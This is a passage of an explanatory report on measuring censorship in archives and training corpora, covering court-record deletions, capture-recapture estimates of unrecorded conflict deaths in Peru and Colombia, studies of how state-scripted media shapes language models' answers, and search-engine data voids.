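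Some removals have innocent explanations. Courts may have taken down duplicates, corrected mistakes or protected people's privacy, and the site's counts are not always reliable. The team argues that none of this can explain why nearly every case of certain crimes disappeared.

The team's copy is also incomplete. Official statistics list about 1.1 million criminal trials in 2015, but the copy contains only about 816,000 judgments from that year. Comparing the copy with the site can't show whether the missing judgments, roughly a quarter of the total, were sensitive.

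#### US federal websites in 2025

Archivists can predict some removals and prepare for them. The End of Term Web Archive, a project run by a group of libraries and other institutions, has copied US federal websites around each change of presidential term since 2008. Within two weeks of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025, federal agencies took down more than 8,000 pages, by *The New York Times*'s count, to comply with new orders on gender and diversity. Some public health datasets disappeared as well.

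In February, Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab released a copy of more than 311,000 datasets from data.gov, the government's data catalogue. That month a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore pages that doctors relied on. A corpus collected in the first days of February would therefore lack some pages that were online in both early January and March.

Every new administration reorganises its websites, so a missing page isn't necessarily a suppressed one. Archives from earlier transitions can show how many pages normally disappear, and whether the usual losses are concentrated on the same subjects. Researchers also need to compare the wording of the pages that remain, because an agency can delete a paragraph without changing the page's address, and a list of dead links would not show the deletion.

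### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on when the suppression happened and what survives outside the censor's reach.

| Suspected suppression | Useful comparison | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| A database drops articles from an old journal | Printed and online editions, article by article | Articles the editors refused to print |
| A government discourages mention of a well-known person | The name's frequency before, during and after, and in other languages | People and events that were unknown beforehand |
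| A website deletes current posts or records | Copies made soon after publication, checked again later | Text that a filter blocked or that nobody dared to write |

These methods can also work together. A sudden drop in how often a politician's name appears in an online newspaper may suggest which months to check against the paper edition. If court records disappear this year, material on the same subjects may be worth saving from other websites before it disappears too.

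None of these methods can find a perfect deletion from the archive alone. If a censor destroys every copy of a report of a killing, fills the gap and removes every later mention of it, the village's archive looks like that of a peaceful village. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need outside evidence, such as a witness or a grave.

Censors often leave references behind. Many of the articles missing from the two Chinese law journals were among the journals' most cited, so authors elsewhere may still refer to them by title, volume and page. A researcher could collect such references and check whether each article is still in the database. This doesn't require a copy of the missing article, although some references won't match any article because an author made a mistake. The method works best for the documents that people cared about most. A short report of a killing in a remote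 village may never have been cited, and in that case deleting it leaves no reference for a researcher to find.

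## Estimating how many events went unrecorded

If two organisations have each listed deaths from the same conflict, researchers can use the number of names on both lists to estimate how many deaths neither recorded. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Human rights researchers usually call it multiple systems estimation.

### Two lists

Suppose a church lists 400 people killed in a district, a hospital lists 300, and 100 names are on both lists. So the hospital recorded a quarter of the deaths on the church's list. If it also recorded a quarter of the deaths the church missed, then its 300 names are a quarter of the total, and 1,200 people died.

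In general, let N be the total number of deaths, A and B the sizes of the two lists, and m the number of names on both. If being on one list makes a death neither more nor less likely to be on the other, the share of list A that also appears on list B should be about the same as the share of all deaths that appear on list B:

m / A = B / N

Rearranging this gives

N = (A × B) / m = (400 × 300) / 100 = 1,200

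The two lists together name 400 + 300 − 100 = 600 people, so another 600 are on neither. The same figures give a coverage of 25% for the hospital list and 33% for the church list, so neither has to be guessed.

The calculation requires both lists to cover the same place and period, and the analyst has to match the names correctly. If 20 of the 100 shared names are spelled differently on the two lists and the analyst misses them, the overlap falls to 80 and the estimate rises to 1,500.

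### When one list depends on another

The hospital might pass names to the church, or families who trust one institution might go to both. Deaths on one list are then more likely than the rest to be on the other, which statisticians call positive dependence. It makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate is too low. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) describes this as common in human rights work. If two groups instead work in different valleys, their lists share few names and the estimate is too high.

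Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure dependence with an odds ratio. This is the odds that a death on list A is also on list B, divided by the same odds for a death that isn't on list A. With two lists,

deaths on neither list = odds ratio × (on A only × on B only) / on both

In the example, 300 deaths are only on the church's list, 200 are only on the hospital's and 100 are on both, so the number on neither is 600 times the odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means the lists are independent and gives a total of 1,200 deaths. A ratio of 2 gives 1,800, and a ratio of one half gives 900. Nobody can calculate the ratio from the two lists alone, because the calculation requires the number of deaths on neither list.

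A third list can help. Suppose a human rights group lists 360 deaths, of which 20 are also on both the church's and the hospital's lists, 60 are on only the church's, 40 are on only the hospital's and 240 are on neither. Because the analyst knows how many of these 360 deaths the church and the hospital both missed, the odds ratio can be calculated as (20 × 240) / (60 × 40) = 2. Among the deaths that the human rights group missed, 80 are on both of the other lists, 240 are on only the church's and 160 are on only the hospital's. If the odds ratio is also 2 for the deaths the group missed, another 960 deaths are on no list. The three lists name 840 people, so the total would be 1,800.

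That last "if" is an assumption that the three lists can't test. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024) explain in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* why adding lists never removes the problem entirely. With K lists, an analyst can count the deaths in 2^K − 1 combinations, such as "on the first and third only", but a model that allows every kind of dependence has 2^K unknowns. The analyst must therefore always assume something about the unlisted deaths, although more lists can make the assumption weaker. In one version of their method, two lists need to be independent only among victims who have similar recorded characteristics and whose deaths all the other lists missed.

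Lists can depend on each other even when their compilers have no contact, because some deaths are easier to record than others. Analysts often deal with this by grouping the deaths by region or perpetrator and estimating each group separately. But estimates for small groups are unstable. Two lists of 40 and 30 names that share 10 imply 120 deaths, and missing just one of those matches raises the estimate to 133.

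### Deaths in Peru

The Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, fought the Peruvian state from 1980 to 2000. In 2003, Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission published an estimate of the deaths. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) describes that study and repeats it with more data. All three researchers had worked on the original, so this was not an outside check.

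The commission had its own list and five others, from the national ombudsman, the Red Cross and three human rights organisations. A team of 18 matched the records and found 21,951 different victims. The analysts combined the four smallest lists, leaving three, and divided the country into 59 regions. They estimated that 69,280 people had died (95% interval 61,007 to 77,551), about two thirds of whom were missing from the lists.

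The Shining Path's killings were the hardest to estimate. The commission's own list contained 9,034 of them, but the other five lists had only 707 records of them in total, so there was little overlap. The analysts therefore estimated the combined killings by the Shining Path and the state, then subtracted a separate estimate of the state's killings. This gave 31,331 killings by the Shining Path and 20,458 by the state.

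#### The dispute over the subtraction

In 2019 Silvio Rendón criticised the subtraction as unusual. Rendón estimated the Shining Path's killings directly in the nine regions with enough data and extrapolated to the other 50, which gave a national figure of 18,341.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit whose researchers had worked on the 2003 study, summarised its reply in a blog post, *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*. *Reality and Risk* concedes that the original work could be better, but rejects Rendón's because the nine regions were not typical of the rest, the direct method did worse in statistical comparisons, and its results were lower than the number of killings that interviewers had documented since 2003. Rendón answered that the subtraction predicts impossible negative numbers of killings, and that the number of documented Shining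 Path killings, by then 17,687, was closer to 18,341 than to 31,331.

That second point is weak, because the number of documented killings is only a minimum. If 18,341 were correct, the lists would have found 96% of the Shining Path's killings. The overlap between the old and new data makes this unlikely. The new data came from a government project that collected names between 2001 and 2006, separately from the commission. It listed 12,442 killings by the Shining Path, and 4,090 of these were among the 9,336 on the commission's six lists. The two-list formula then gives

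(9,336 × 12,442) / 4,090 ≈ 28,400

If there had been only 18,341 killings, two independent lists of this size would have shared about 6,300 names. The lists could have shared fewer names if the two projects mostly worked in different places, so 28,400 is a rough figure. This figure supports the size of the commission's estimate but doesn't resolve the objection about negative numbers.

#### The new estimate

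The government list also confirmed that the earlier lists had missed many deaths, since it named about 13,000 victims who were on none of them. Using all seven lists and 26 regions, Manrique-Vallier and colleagues recommend an estimate of 58,234 deaths, with a 95% interval from 56,741 to 61,289. Their model sorts victims into groups that have different chances of appearing on each list, and it starts from a mild assumption that those chances are fairly high. With a looser assumption, the estimate is 65,958, with an interval from 61,462 to 75,387. Both versions attribute about 34,000 deaths to the Shining Path.

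An exploratory version that did not divide the country into regions gave 80,562. The recommended figure is below the entire 2003 interval. These intervals measure uncertainty within one model, and here the choice of model and data affected the estimate more.

### Killings in Colombia

Colombia's truth commission and the special court for its armed conflict worked with HRDAG on a much larger collection. Rozo Ángel and Gargiulo describe the work in *Analyzing patterns of violence in Colombia using more than 100 databases*. The team combined almost 12.9 million records from 112 databases, merged those that referred to the same person, and statistically filled in missing details, such as whether a killing belonged to the conflict. The project's methods report, JEP-CEV-HRDAG (2022), gives 450,666 documented conflict killings between 1985 and 2018. It estimates the total, including undocumented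 killings, at 813,707, with an interval from 777,852 to 852,756.

A correction in April 2025 lowered that total by 22%, to roughly 635,000, which is far outside the original interval. Gargiulo, Amado and colleagues (2025), in *Actualización de los datos del proyecto conjunto JEP-CEV-HRDAG*, explain that one source had wrongly included indirect victims, people who suffered from a killing but were not themselves killed. Most of these names appeared in only one source, which raised the estimate by making the lists seem to overlap less. If the hospital's list contained 60 extra names like these, the formula would give (400 × 360) / 100 = 1,440, adding 240 deaths to the estimate. The correction hardly changed each armed group's share of the killings.

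Coverage can be much better for prominent victims. For 2020, HRDAG's *Colombia* page gives 338 documented killings of social movement leaders and an estimated total between 342 and 496. If that range is right, organisations had recorded at least two thirds of the killings. Applying that rate to killings of farm workers in remote areas would probably greatly underestimate the total.

### Deaths hidden from every list

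JEP-CEV-HRDAG notes that many families and witnesses in Colombia did not report a death because doing so could put their own lives at risk. If fear makes people less likely to talk to any organisation, the lists become positively dependent and the estimate is too low. If fear stops people from talking altogether, the method can't detect those deaths.

Suppose soldiers in the district hid another 500 deaths from both the church and the hospital, so that 1,700 people died in total. The two lists would still contain 400 and 300 names and share 100, so the formula would still give 1,200, as it would if the soldiers had hidden 5,000 deaths. The formula can only estimate how many deaths had some chance of appearing on a list.

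Adding another list with the same gap can create false confidence in the estimate. If a newspaper listed 240 deaths and shared 80 names with the church and 60 with the hospital, every pair of lists would give an estimate of exactly 1,200 deaths. All three lists lack the same 500 deaths, so their agreement would not show that the estimate is right.

A list that the soldiers could not influence would solve the problem. Say a forensic team opens graves across the district and identifies 170 bodies, a tenth of all the dead. About 50 of them would be people whose deaths the soldiers hid. Of the other 120, a third, or 40, would be on the church's list. The formula then gives (400 × 170) / 40 = 1,700, which is correct even though the church's list contains none of the hidden deaths. This works only if the team finds hidden and known deaths at the same rate. If it digs only where families have asked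 it to, it will miss many of the same people as the church did.

### Worst-case bounds

When no assumption about dependence is safe, an analyst can report a range instead of a single estimate. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification. It starts from what the data allow with no assumptions and then shows how far each added assumption narrows the range. Sun and colleagues apply it to overlapping lists, in a study of people who inject drugs in Brussels. For the church and the hospital, it gives these results:

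| Assumption about the two lists | Deaths on neither list | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or more | 600 or more |
| No negative dependence (odds ratio of at least 1) | 600 or more | 1,200 or more |
| Odds ratio between 1 and 3 | 600 to 1,800 | 1,200 to 2,400 |
| Independence (odds ratio of 1) | 600 | 1,200 |

Chance variation in the overlap would widen these ranges somewhat.

The 500 hidden deaths bring the number on neither list to 1,100, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8. An analyst who allowed ratios up to 3 would get a range that includes the true total of 1,700. With 5,000 hidden deaths, the ratio would be above 9 and the true total would be far outside that range. Setting an upper limit on the ratio therefore means deciding how much suppression is plausible, which can't be judged from the lists but can sometimes be judged from other evidence. For example, if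 an honest census finds 2,000 of the district's residents unaccounted for, at most 2,000 residents died.

### Why copied web pages are not separate lists

A training corpus may contain hundreds of web pages about the same conflict, but not every site counts as a separate list, because websites copy from one another. If a site copies the church's list in full, the formula gives (400 × 400) / 400 = 400, which would mean that the church had missed nobody. Partial copying also lowers the estimate. If the hospital added 150 more of the church's names to its own 300, the lists would share 250 names and the estimate would fall from 1,200 to 720.

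Two pages count as separate lists only if their authors learned of the deaths independently. Identical misspellings or the same wrong date suggest that they did not. In Colombia, JEP-CEV-HRDAG found groups of sources that often documented the same cases as each other but shared relatively few with sources outside the group. The team did not estimate unrecorded forced displacement, because a single official register dominated the records.

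A list from outside the corpus is more useful. A researcher could take the hospital's 300 deaths and search the corpus for each one. If 30 appear, the corpus covers about 10% of the deaths that hospitals record. It probably covers a smaller share of the deaths that soldiers tried to hide, so using 10% for those would likely overstate how strongly silence suggests that no such death occurred.

The estimated total can also help set the prior. If 600 deaths are on neither list and 3,000 villages have no listed death, at most a fifth of those villages had a killing, provided nobody hid further deaths from both lists. The estimate can't show which villages those were.

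## What a model learns from a censored body of text

A government can shape a training corpus by removing text and by adding it. Suppose a ministry bans reports of killings in a district and also orders fifty newspapers to print that the year was peaceful. If the papers would have printed this whether or not there were killings, the fifty articles have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a careful reader would ignore them. A model trained on them gets fifty examples of the claim and none that contradict it. Most research on models and censored text has measured the combined effects of removal and addition.

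### Two Chinese encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, a similar site run by the Chinese company Baidu. China blocked Chinese Wikipedia on and off for years and has blocked all of it since 2015. Baidu Baike is available there, but reviewers check each edit before it appears, and pages on sensitive subjects such as national leaders may cite only government outlets. Some subjects have no page, and when Yang and Roberts tried to create one for Wu'erkaixi, a leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the site returned an error. Baidu Baike therefore lacks some of Wikipedia's text and has more in the government's own wording.

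The study used word embeddings, a technique older than today's large language models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers (300 of them here), which an algorithm adjusts until words that occur in similar contexts have lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a word t, such as "election", Yang and Roberts calculated

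s(t) = average cosine of t with positive words − average cosine of t with negative words

Suppose "election" has an average similarity of 0.30 to words like "stability" and 0.20 to words like "chaos" in the Wikipedia embeddings. Its score is the difference, 0.10. If the averages in the Baidu Baike embeddings are 0.22 and 0.26, its score there is −0.04, which means "election" is closer to words like "chaos" than to words like "stability".

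Yang and Roberts averaged the scores over groups of related words, then divided the difference between the two encyclopedias' averages by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative result means Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

| Subject | Using words for stability and chaos | Using general words of praise and blame |
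|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the differences fit what the party promotes and discourages, although chance could easily explain the two figures nearest zero. The last row is odd because dissidents seem to fare better in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia when the comparison uses general words of praise and blame. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about dissidents for the algorithm to learn stable associations. Wikipedia was a sixteenth of Baidu Baike's size, yet it had more pages linking to two thirds of the 18 people in this group. If this explanation is right, removing text about someone may leave a model with erratic associations rather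 than hostile ones.

These differences also affected another task. Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines and changing only the embeddings. They tested the programs on more than 12,000 headlines about the sensitive subjects. In the most accurate type of program, the Baidu Baike version was right 82.8% of the time and the Wikipedia version 81.6%.

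But the mistakes differed. The Baidu Baike versions tended to rate headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than the Wikipedia versions did, and headlines about people the party praises more positively. There was no clear difference for headlines about the party itself or about surveillance. In one headline, Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and a Wikipedia version labelled it positive, while the matching Baidu Baike version labelled it negative. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

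Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they could not separate censorship from the other differences between the two sites. The sites have different editors, for instance, and censorship affects who becomes an editor and what they know.

### State-scripted text in training data

Both researchers later joined a larger project on language models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies, five of them about China. The team calls its subject state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or curates, whichever outlet prints it.

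The team began with about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to scripts from China's central government. It added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. It then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl.

To compare two documents, the team counted the five-word sequences in each and calculated the cosine between the two sets of counts. They treated a score of 0.2 or more as a match. If two documents are equally long and neither repeats a sequence, a score of 0.2 means they share a fifth of their sequences. Two assistants checked pairs just above this threshold, and one judged that 86% involved copying, while the other judged that 95% did.

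About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated wording. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the search term. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. The same method matched only 0.13% of documents to Chinese Wikipedia, so matches to state-coordinated wording were about 12 times as common.

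Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site and an online fiction publisher's. Most matched documents shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, and the team thinks standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked every government and news site would therefore miss most of this text.

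In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders judged whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of propaganda outlets missed most of the supporting results, because mainstream sites also carried such material.

#### Memorised phrases

Companies don't publish the training corpora of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced something very close to the last ten.

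The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for ordinary web phrases. These rates understate how much state text the models learned from, since models can repeat only a small part of their training text.

Although official language is formulaic, memorisation is a better explanation for the models' completions than good guessing. The team looked at how each phrase's opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only one continuation appeared for 44% of the ordinary phrases, compared with 6.5% of the state phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess. The models also reproduced some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles.

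### Extra training on scripted news

Finding state text in a corpus doesn't show that it changes a model's answers. Ideally, Waight and colleagues would have trained many large models from scratch on different mixtures of text, but that was too expensive. They instead continued the training of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

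- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary CulturaX pages of similar length, without those that resembled state-coordinated media

The team then used the same mostly English examples to train every version to answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the version's answer was more favourable to China's government than the answer from a version with no extra Chinese training. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

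Training on any of the three sets of documents made the model's answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After 6,400 scripted articles, the answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure how much more favourable it was. Scripted news also had the largest effect when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own.

The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the change could be. The version without extra training and the one trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy, while the one trained on other state-controlled news answered no but called the system a hybrid. Single answers can be erratic, though. When asked whether local elections are fair, the version trained on ordinary web pages answered yes and wrongly described China's elections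 as multi-party.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. English answers changed less. This fits the finding by Oji and colleagues that when they deleted Persian sentences, English text replaced little of what a small model lost.

The results held for a newer model, Llama 3.1, but were weaker when the team used Chinese examples to teach the models to answer questions. The experiment may exaggerate the effect on commercial models, because the scripted articles came last in training and later text tends to have more influence. It shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it did not measure how much such news has changed the answers of any commercial model.

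### The same question in two languages

If models draw mainly on Chinese text to answer in Chinese, state-coordinated media should affect their Chinese answers more than their English ones. Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, then asked nine assistants which answer was more favourable. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

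The team repeated the test on more models, with another model as the judge. For questions about China, the Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model in each pair had the higher rate, so greater capability did not remove the problem. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

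The researchers had written these questions themselves, and some were as blunt as whether a leader was a dictator. The team therefore repeated the test with 822 real messages to ChatGPT and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The Chinese answers were again more favourable.

### Thirty-seven countries

In the last of the six studies, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language, such as Vietnam, Turkey and Finland. When a language is spoken mainly in one country, much of the text in that language comes from that country's media. They asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom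 Index.

In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In the freest countries, they were about as favourable as the English answers or somewhat less so. The team notes that competing news outlets often find a market for bad news. The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders, possibly because the Claude models were reluctant to discuss them.

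All these tests used models that were already old when the paper appeared. For a companion website, Waight and colleagues used newer models to repeat the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the country study. The newer models completed far more of the phrases than the older ones had, and still completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones. Each newer model was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

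The repeated study of 38 countries found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much the national language favoured the government, where −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. So the problem has persisted beyond at least one generation of models.

Among nine newer models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Its corpus may not be the reason, since developers can also train a finished model to avoid or soften certain answers.

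### Do languages differ for other reasons?

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English. A model could learn that difference from ordinary forum posts, without any scripts or censors. Waight and colleagues treat this as the main alternative explanation, and several of their checks address it.

The training experiment is the most direct check. Scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese news on similar topics from the same years, so the Chinese language alone can't account for the result. However, the topics were matched loosely, and a category such as "local politics" could contain scripted articles about party leaders and unscripted ones about road repairs.

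For the country study, the team tested whether the languages of less free countries simply produced warmer answers about everything by asking about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. The same pattern generally didn't appear, though answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom were somewhat more favourable to China. The original pattern held when the team replaced English with Spanish and then Chinese as the language of comparison, except for Claude Sonnet in the comparison with Chinese.

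These checks make it unlikely that the results come from a generally positive tone or from something peculiar to English, but they don't rule out patriotism. People in countries with less press freedom may write more warmly about their own country for reasons largely unrelated to the press, such as a recent war or rapid economic growth. The training experiment shows that state text can have such an effect, but it involved only Chinese text. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive but argue that state control best explains all six together.

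That seems reasonable for China, where the team traced the wording itself. For the other countries, the evidence is a correlation. A stronger test would be to train one model on text from before a sudden change in a country's press laws and another on text from after it. National pride usually changes more slowly than a law, so a sudden difference between the models would be hard to attribute to national pride.

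### State media in 114 languages

The effect of state media on a model probably depends on how much other text exists in the language. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a group of training corpora built from Common Crawl. They identified the articles by web address, using a database that rates outlets by how closely a government controls them. The collection covers 114 languages and includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

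State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, the highest share of any language. The share was 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. The corpus has just 166,000 Uyghur pages, so fewer than 30,000 state media pages were enough to reach that share.

The Uyghur figure covers state media from any government, not just China's. The database includes Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster that has long published in Uyghur. Outlets rated as government-controlled in the database account for 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, and the rest come from outlets with no rating.

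The Chinese figure of 0.2% is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, whereas Waight's team counted shared wording wherever it appeared. Counting by outlet will therefore often understate a state's influence on a corpus.

#### A share that rose because other text disappeared

Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, mainly because pages from independent public broadcasters became rarer. Out of every 100,000 English pages, the number from independent public broadcasters fell from about 220 to 13, while the number from controlled outlets rose only from about 140 to 177. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%.

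Li and colleagues trace the change to two events. In late 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled. From late 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold, which the team attributes to publishers blocking the programs that collect web text. Much of the final rise therefore came from the removal of independent pages, which no government caused.

The exact percentages depend on how the database classifies outlets. Li and colleagues applied its 2025 ratings to every year, and the US government's foreign broadcasters had just changed from independent to controlled in those ratings. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

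The share of controlled pages in a corpus doesn't show whether controlled pages were added or independent ones were removed. If a corpus has 60 controlled pages and 40 independent ones, deleting 36 of the independent pages raises the controlled share from 60% to 94%. Adding 540 controlled pages instead has the same effect.

### Separating added text from removed text

Each of these comparisons changes what a state added, what it removed, or both.

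| Comparison | Added text | Removed text |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu Baike and Wikipedia | Differs | Differs |
| Matched documents and memorised phrases | Measured | Not measured |
| Extra training on scripted and on other state-controlled news | Differs | Roughly the same, since both come from censored newspapers |
| Answers in Chinese and in English | Differs | Differs |
| Countries with more and less press freedom | Differs | Differs |

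Only the training experiment isolates the effect of added text. The country study can't separate it from the effect of censorship, because governments that censor heavily usually promote their own message too. When Waight and colleagues replaced the press freedom index with separate measures of internet censorship and of how well a government can deliver a single doctrine through the media, both measures gave similar results.

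None of the comparisons isolates the effect of what a censor removed. Oji and colleagues, among others, have deleted text and measured which facts models lost, but they removed ordinary facts rather than those a censor would choose. The studies of state media measure how favourable an answer is, not whether it denies a particular event, so they can't show how often training on censored text would lead to false answers that a district was peaceful.

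Developers can filter propaganda out of training data, but they can't restore censored text the same way. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, explains that Russian web text on some subjects mostly gives the state's view because the law suppresses the alternatives. The model's developers therefore filter Russian text by topic as well as by web address. This keeps out a good deal of propaganda, but it can't supply the articles that Russian law kept off the web, so the model may have little Russian text to learn from on the filtered topics.

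#### An experiment on removal

To isolate the effect of removal, researchers need a collection whose deleted documents survive. The copy of Chinese court decisions kept by Liebman and colleagues would work, because it includes judgments that have since disappeared from the official site. A team could train one small model on the full copy and another on only the judgments that stayed online. A third model, trained on the full copy with an equally large random portion removed, would serve as a control, as in the Persian experiment.

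Adding scripted news to half of the models would then measure both effects in one experiment. In this example with invented results, the figures are the percentage of questions about the deleted cases that each model answers correctly:

| | No scripted news | Scripted news added |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments kept | 60% | 50% |
| Censored judgments removed | 40% | 10% |

Removal alone lowers the score by 20 points and addition alone by 10, but together they lower it by 50. This could happen if scripted claims have more influence when nothing in the corpus contradicts them. A comparison like the one between Baidu Baike and Wikipedia would show only the 50-point difference, with no way to separate the effects of removal and addition.

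The models would have to start without any knowledge of the deleted cases. Waight and colleagues continued training an existing model, which takes little compute and works for adding text, but can't remove what the model has already learned. That may be partly why there is better evidence about adding text than about removing it.

This experiment would still leave out text that censorship stopped people from writing. Yang and Roberts describe research on China's 2005 block of Wikipedia, which found that contributions to the Chinese edition fell even among users who weren't blocked, because they had fewer readers to write for.

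## What fills the gap when reliable sources are scarce

If a censor takes every report of a killing off the web, people who search for it will still find whatever else matches. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so their answers depend on those results as well as on what the model learned in training.

### Data voids

A data void is a search term or question for which little or no reliable material is available. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) illustrates it with Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly material that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town.

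A search engine can rank only the pages it has. A page that would come thousandth for "basketball" can come first for "Harrold-Oklaunion" because there are no better pages to compete with it. Anyone could get a new website onto the first page of those results with a little work, and fewer than 3% of Bing searches led to a second page. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines of the time never indicated that there was too little information, because their designers had built them to return something.

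A reader who sees ten odd-looking websites in a list has a hint that something is wrong. A chatbot may hide the problem by turning the same pages into one fluent paragraph.

Golebiewski and boyd sort data voids into five types in a longer edition of the report. The examples below for outdated terms and fragmented concepts are invented.

- **Breaking news:** In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a Texas town that few people had ever searched for. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had tied its name to the left-wing movement Antifa. *Newsweek* then ran a headline saying that Antifa was responsible "according to far-right media", and search results cut off those last words.
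- **Problematic queries:** Few people except white supremacists used the phrase "black on white crime" on websites. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that searching for it had changed him.
- **Strategic new terms:** After the Charleston murders, news coverage filled that void, so white nationalists moved to a new phrase, "white victims of crimes by blacks".
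- **Outdated terms:** If a district changes its name, journalists stop using the old one before the public does. Someone can then fill the results for the old name with false stories.
- **Fragmented concepts:** If a government calls a killing a "security operation" and exiles call it a massacre, a search for either phrase finds mostly one side's account.

### Voids with and without a censor

Many voids exist without anyone hiding information, as with Harrold-Oklaunion. Commercial decisions can also leave a gap. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China are free to read.

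Coverage of neighbouring subjects can help show whether a void is suspicious. Few people write about anything in Harrold-Oklaunion, so a search for its police should find about as little as a search for its football team. If a district has hundreds of pages about football and none about its police, obscurity alone doesn't explain the void.

Golebiewski and boyd warn that removing bad pages won't fix a data void, because new bad pages can replace them unless someone publishes good ones. A government can exploit this by removing the good pages and publishing its own. Suppose the web contains 40 accurate reports of a killing and 5 articles denying it, and a search engine picks its first ten results from these at random. On average, about nine of the ten will be accurate, but if the government removes all the accurate reports, the search will return only denials.

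| | Accurate reports | Denials | Denials among the first ten results, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 40 | 5 | 1.1 |
| A propagandist adds 30 denials | 40 | 35 | 4.7 |
| A censor removes 38 reports | 2 | 5 | 5 (of only 7 results) |
| Both | 2 | 35 | 9.5 |

Removing reports also reduces the number of denials a propagandist needs to outnumber them. With all 40 reports available, a propagandist would need 760 pages of denials to make up 95% of the total, but only 38 if a censor had removed all but two of the reports.

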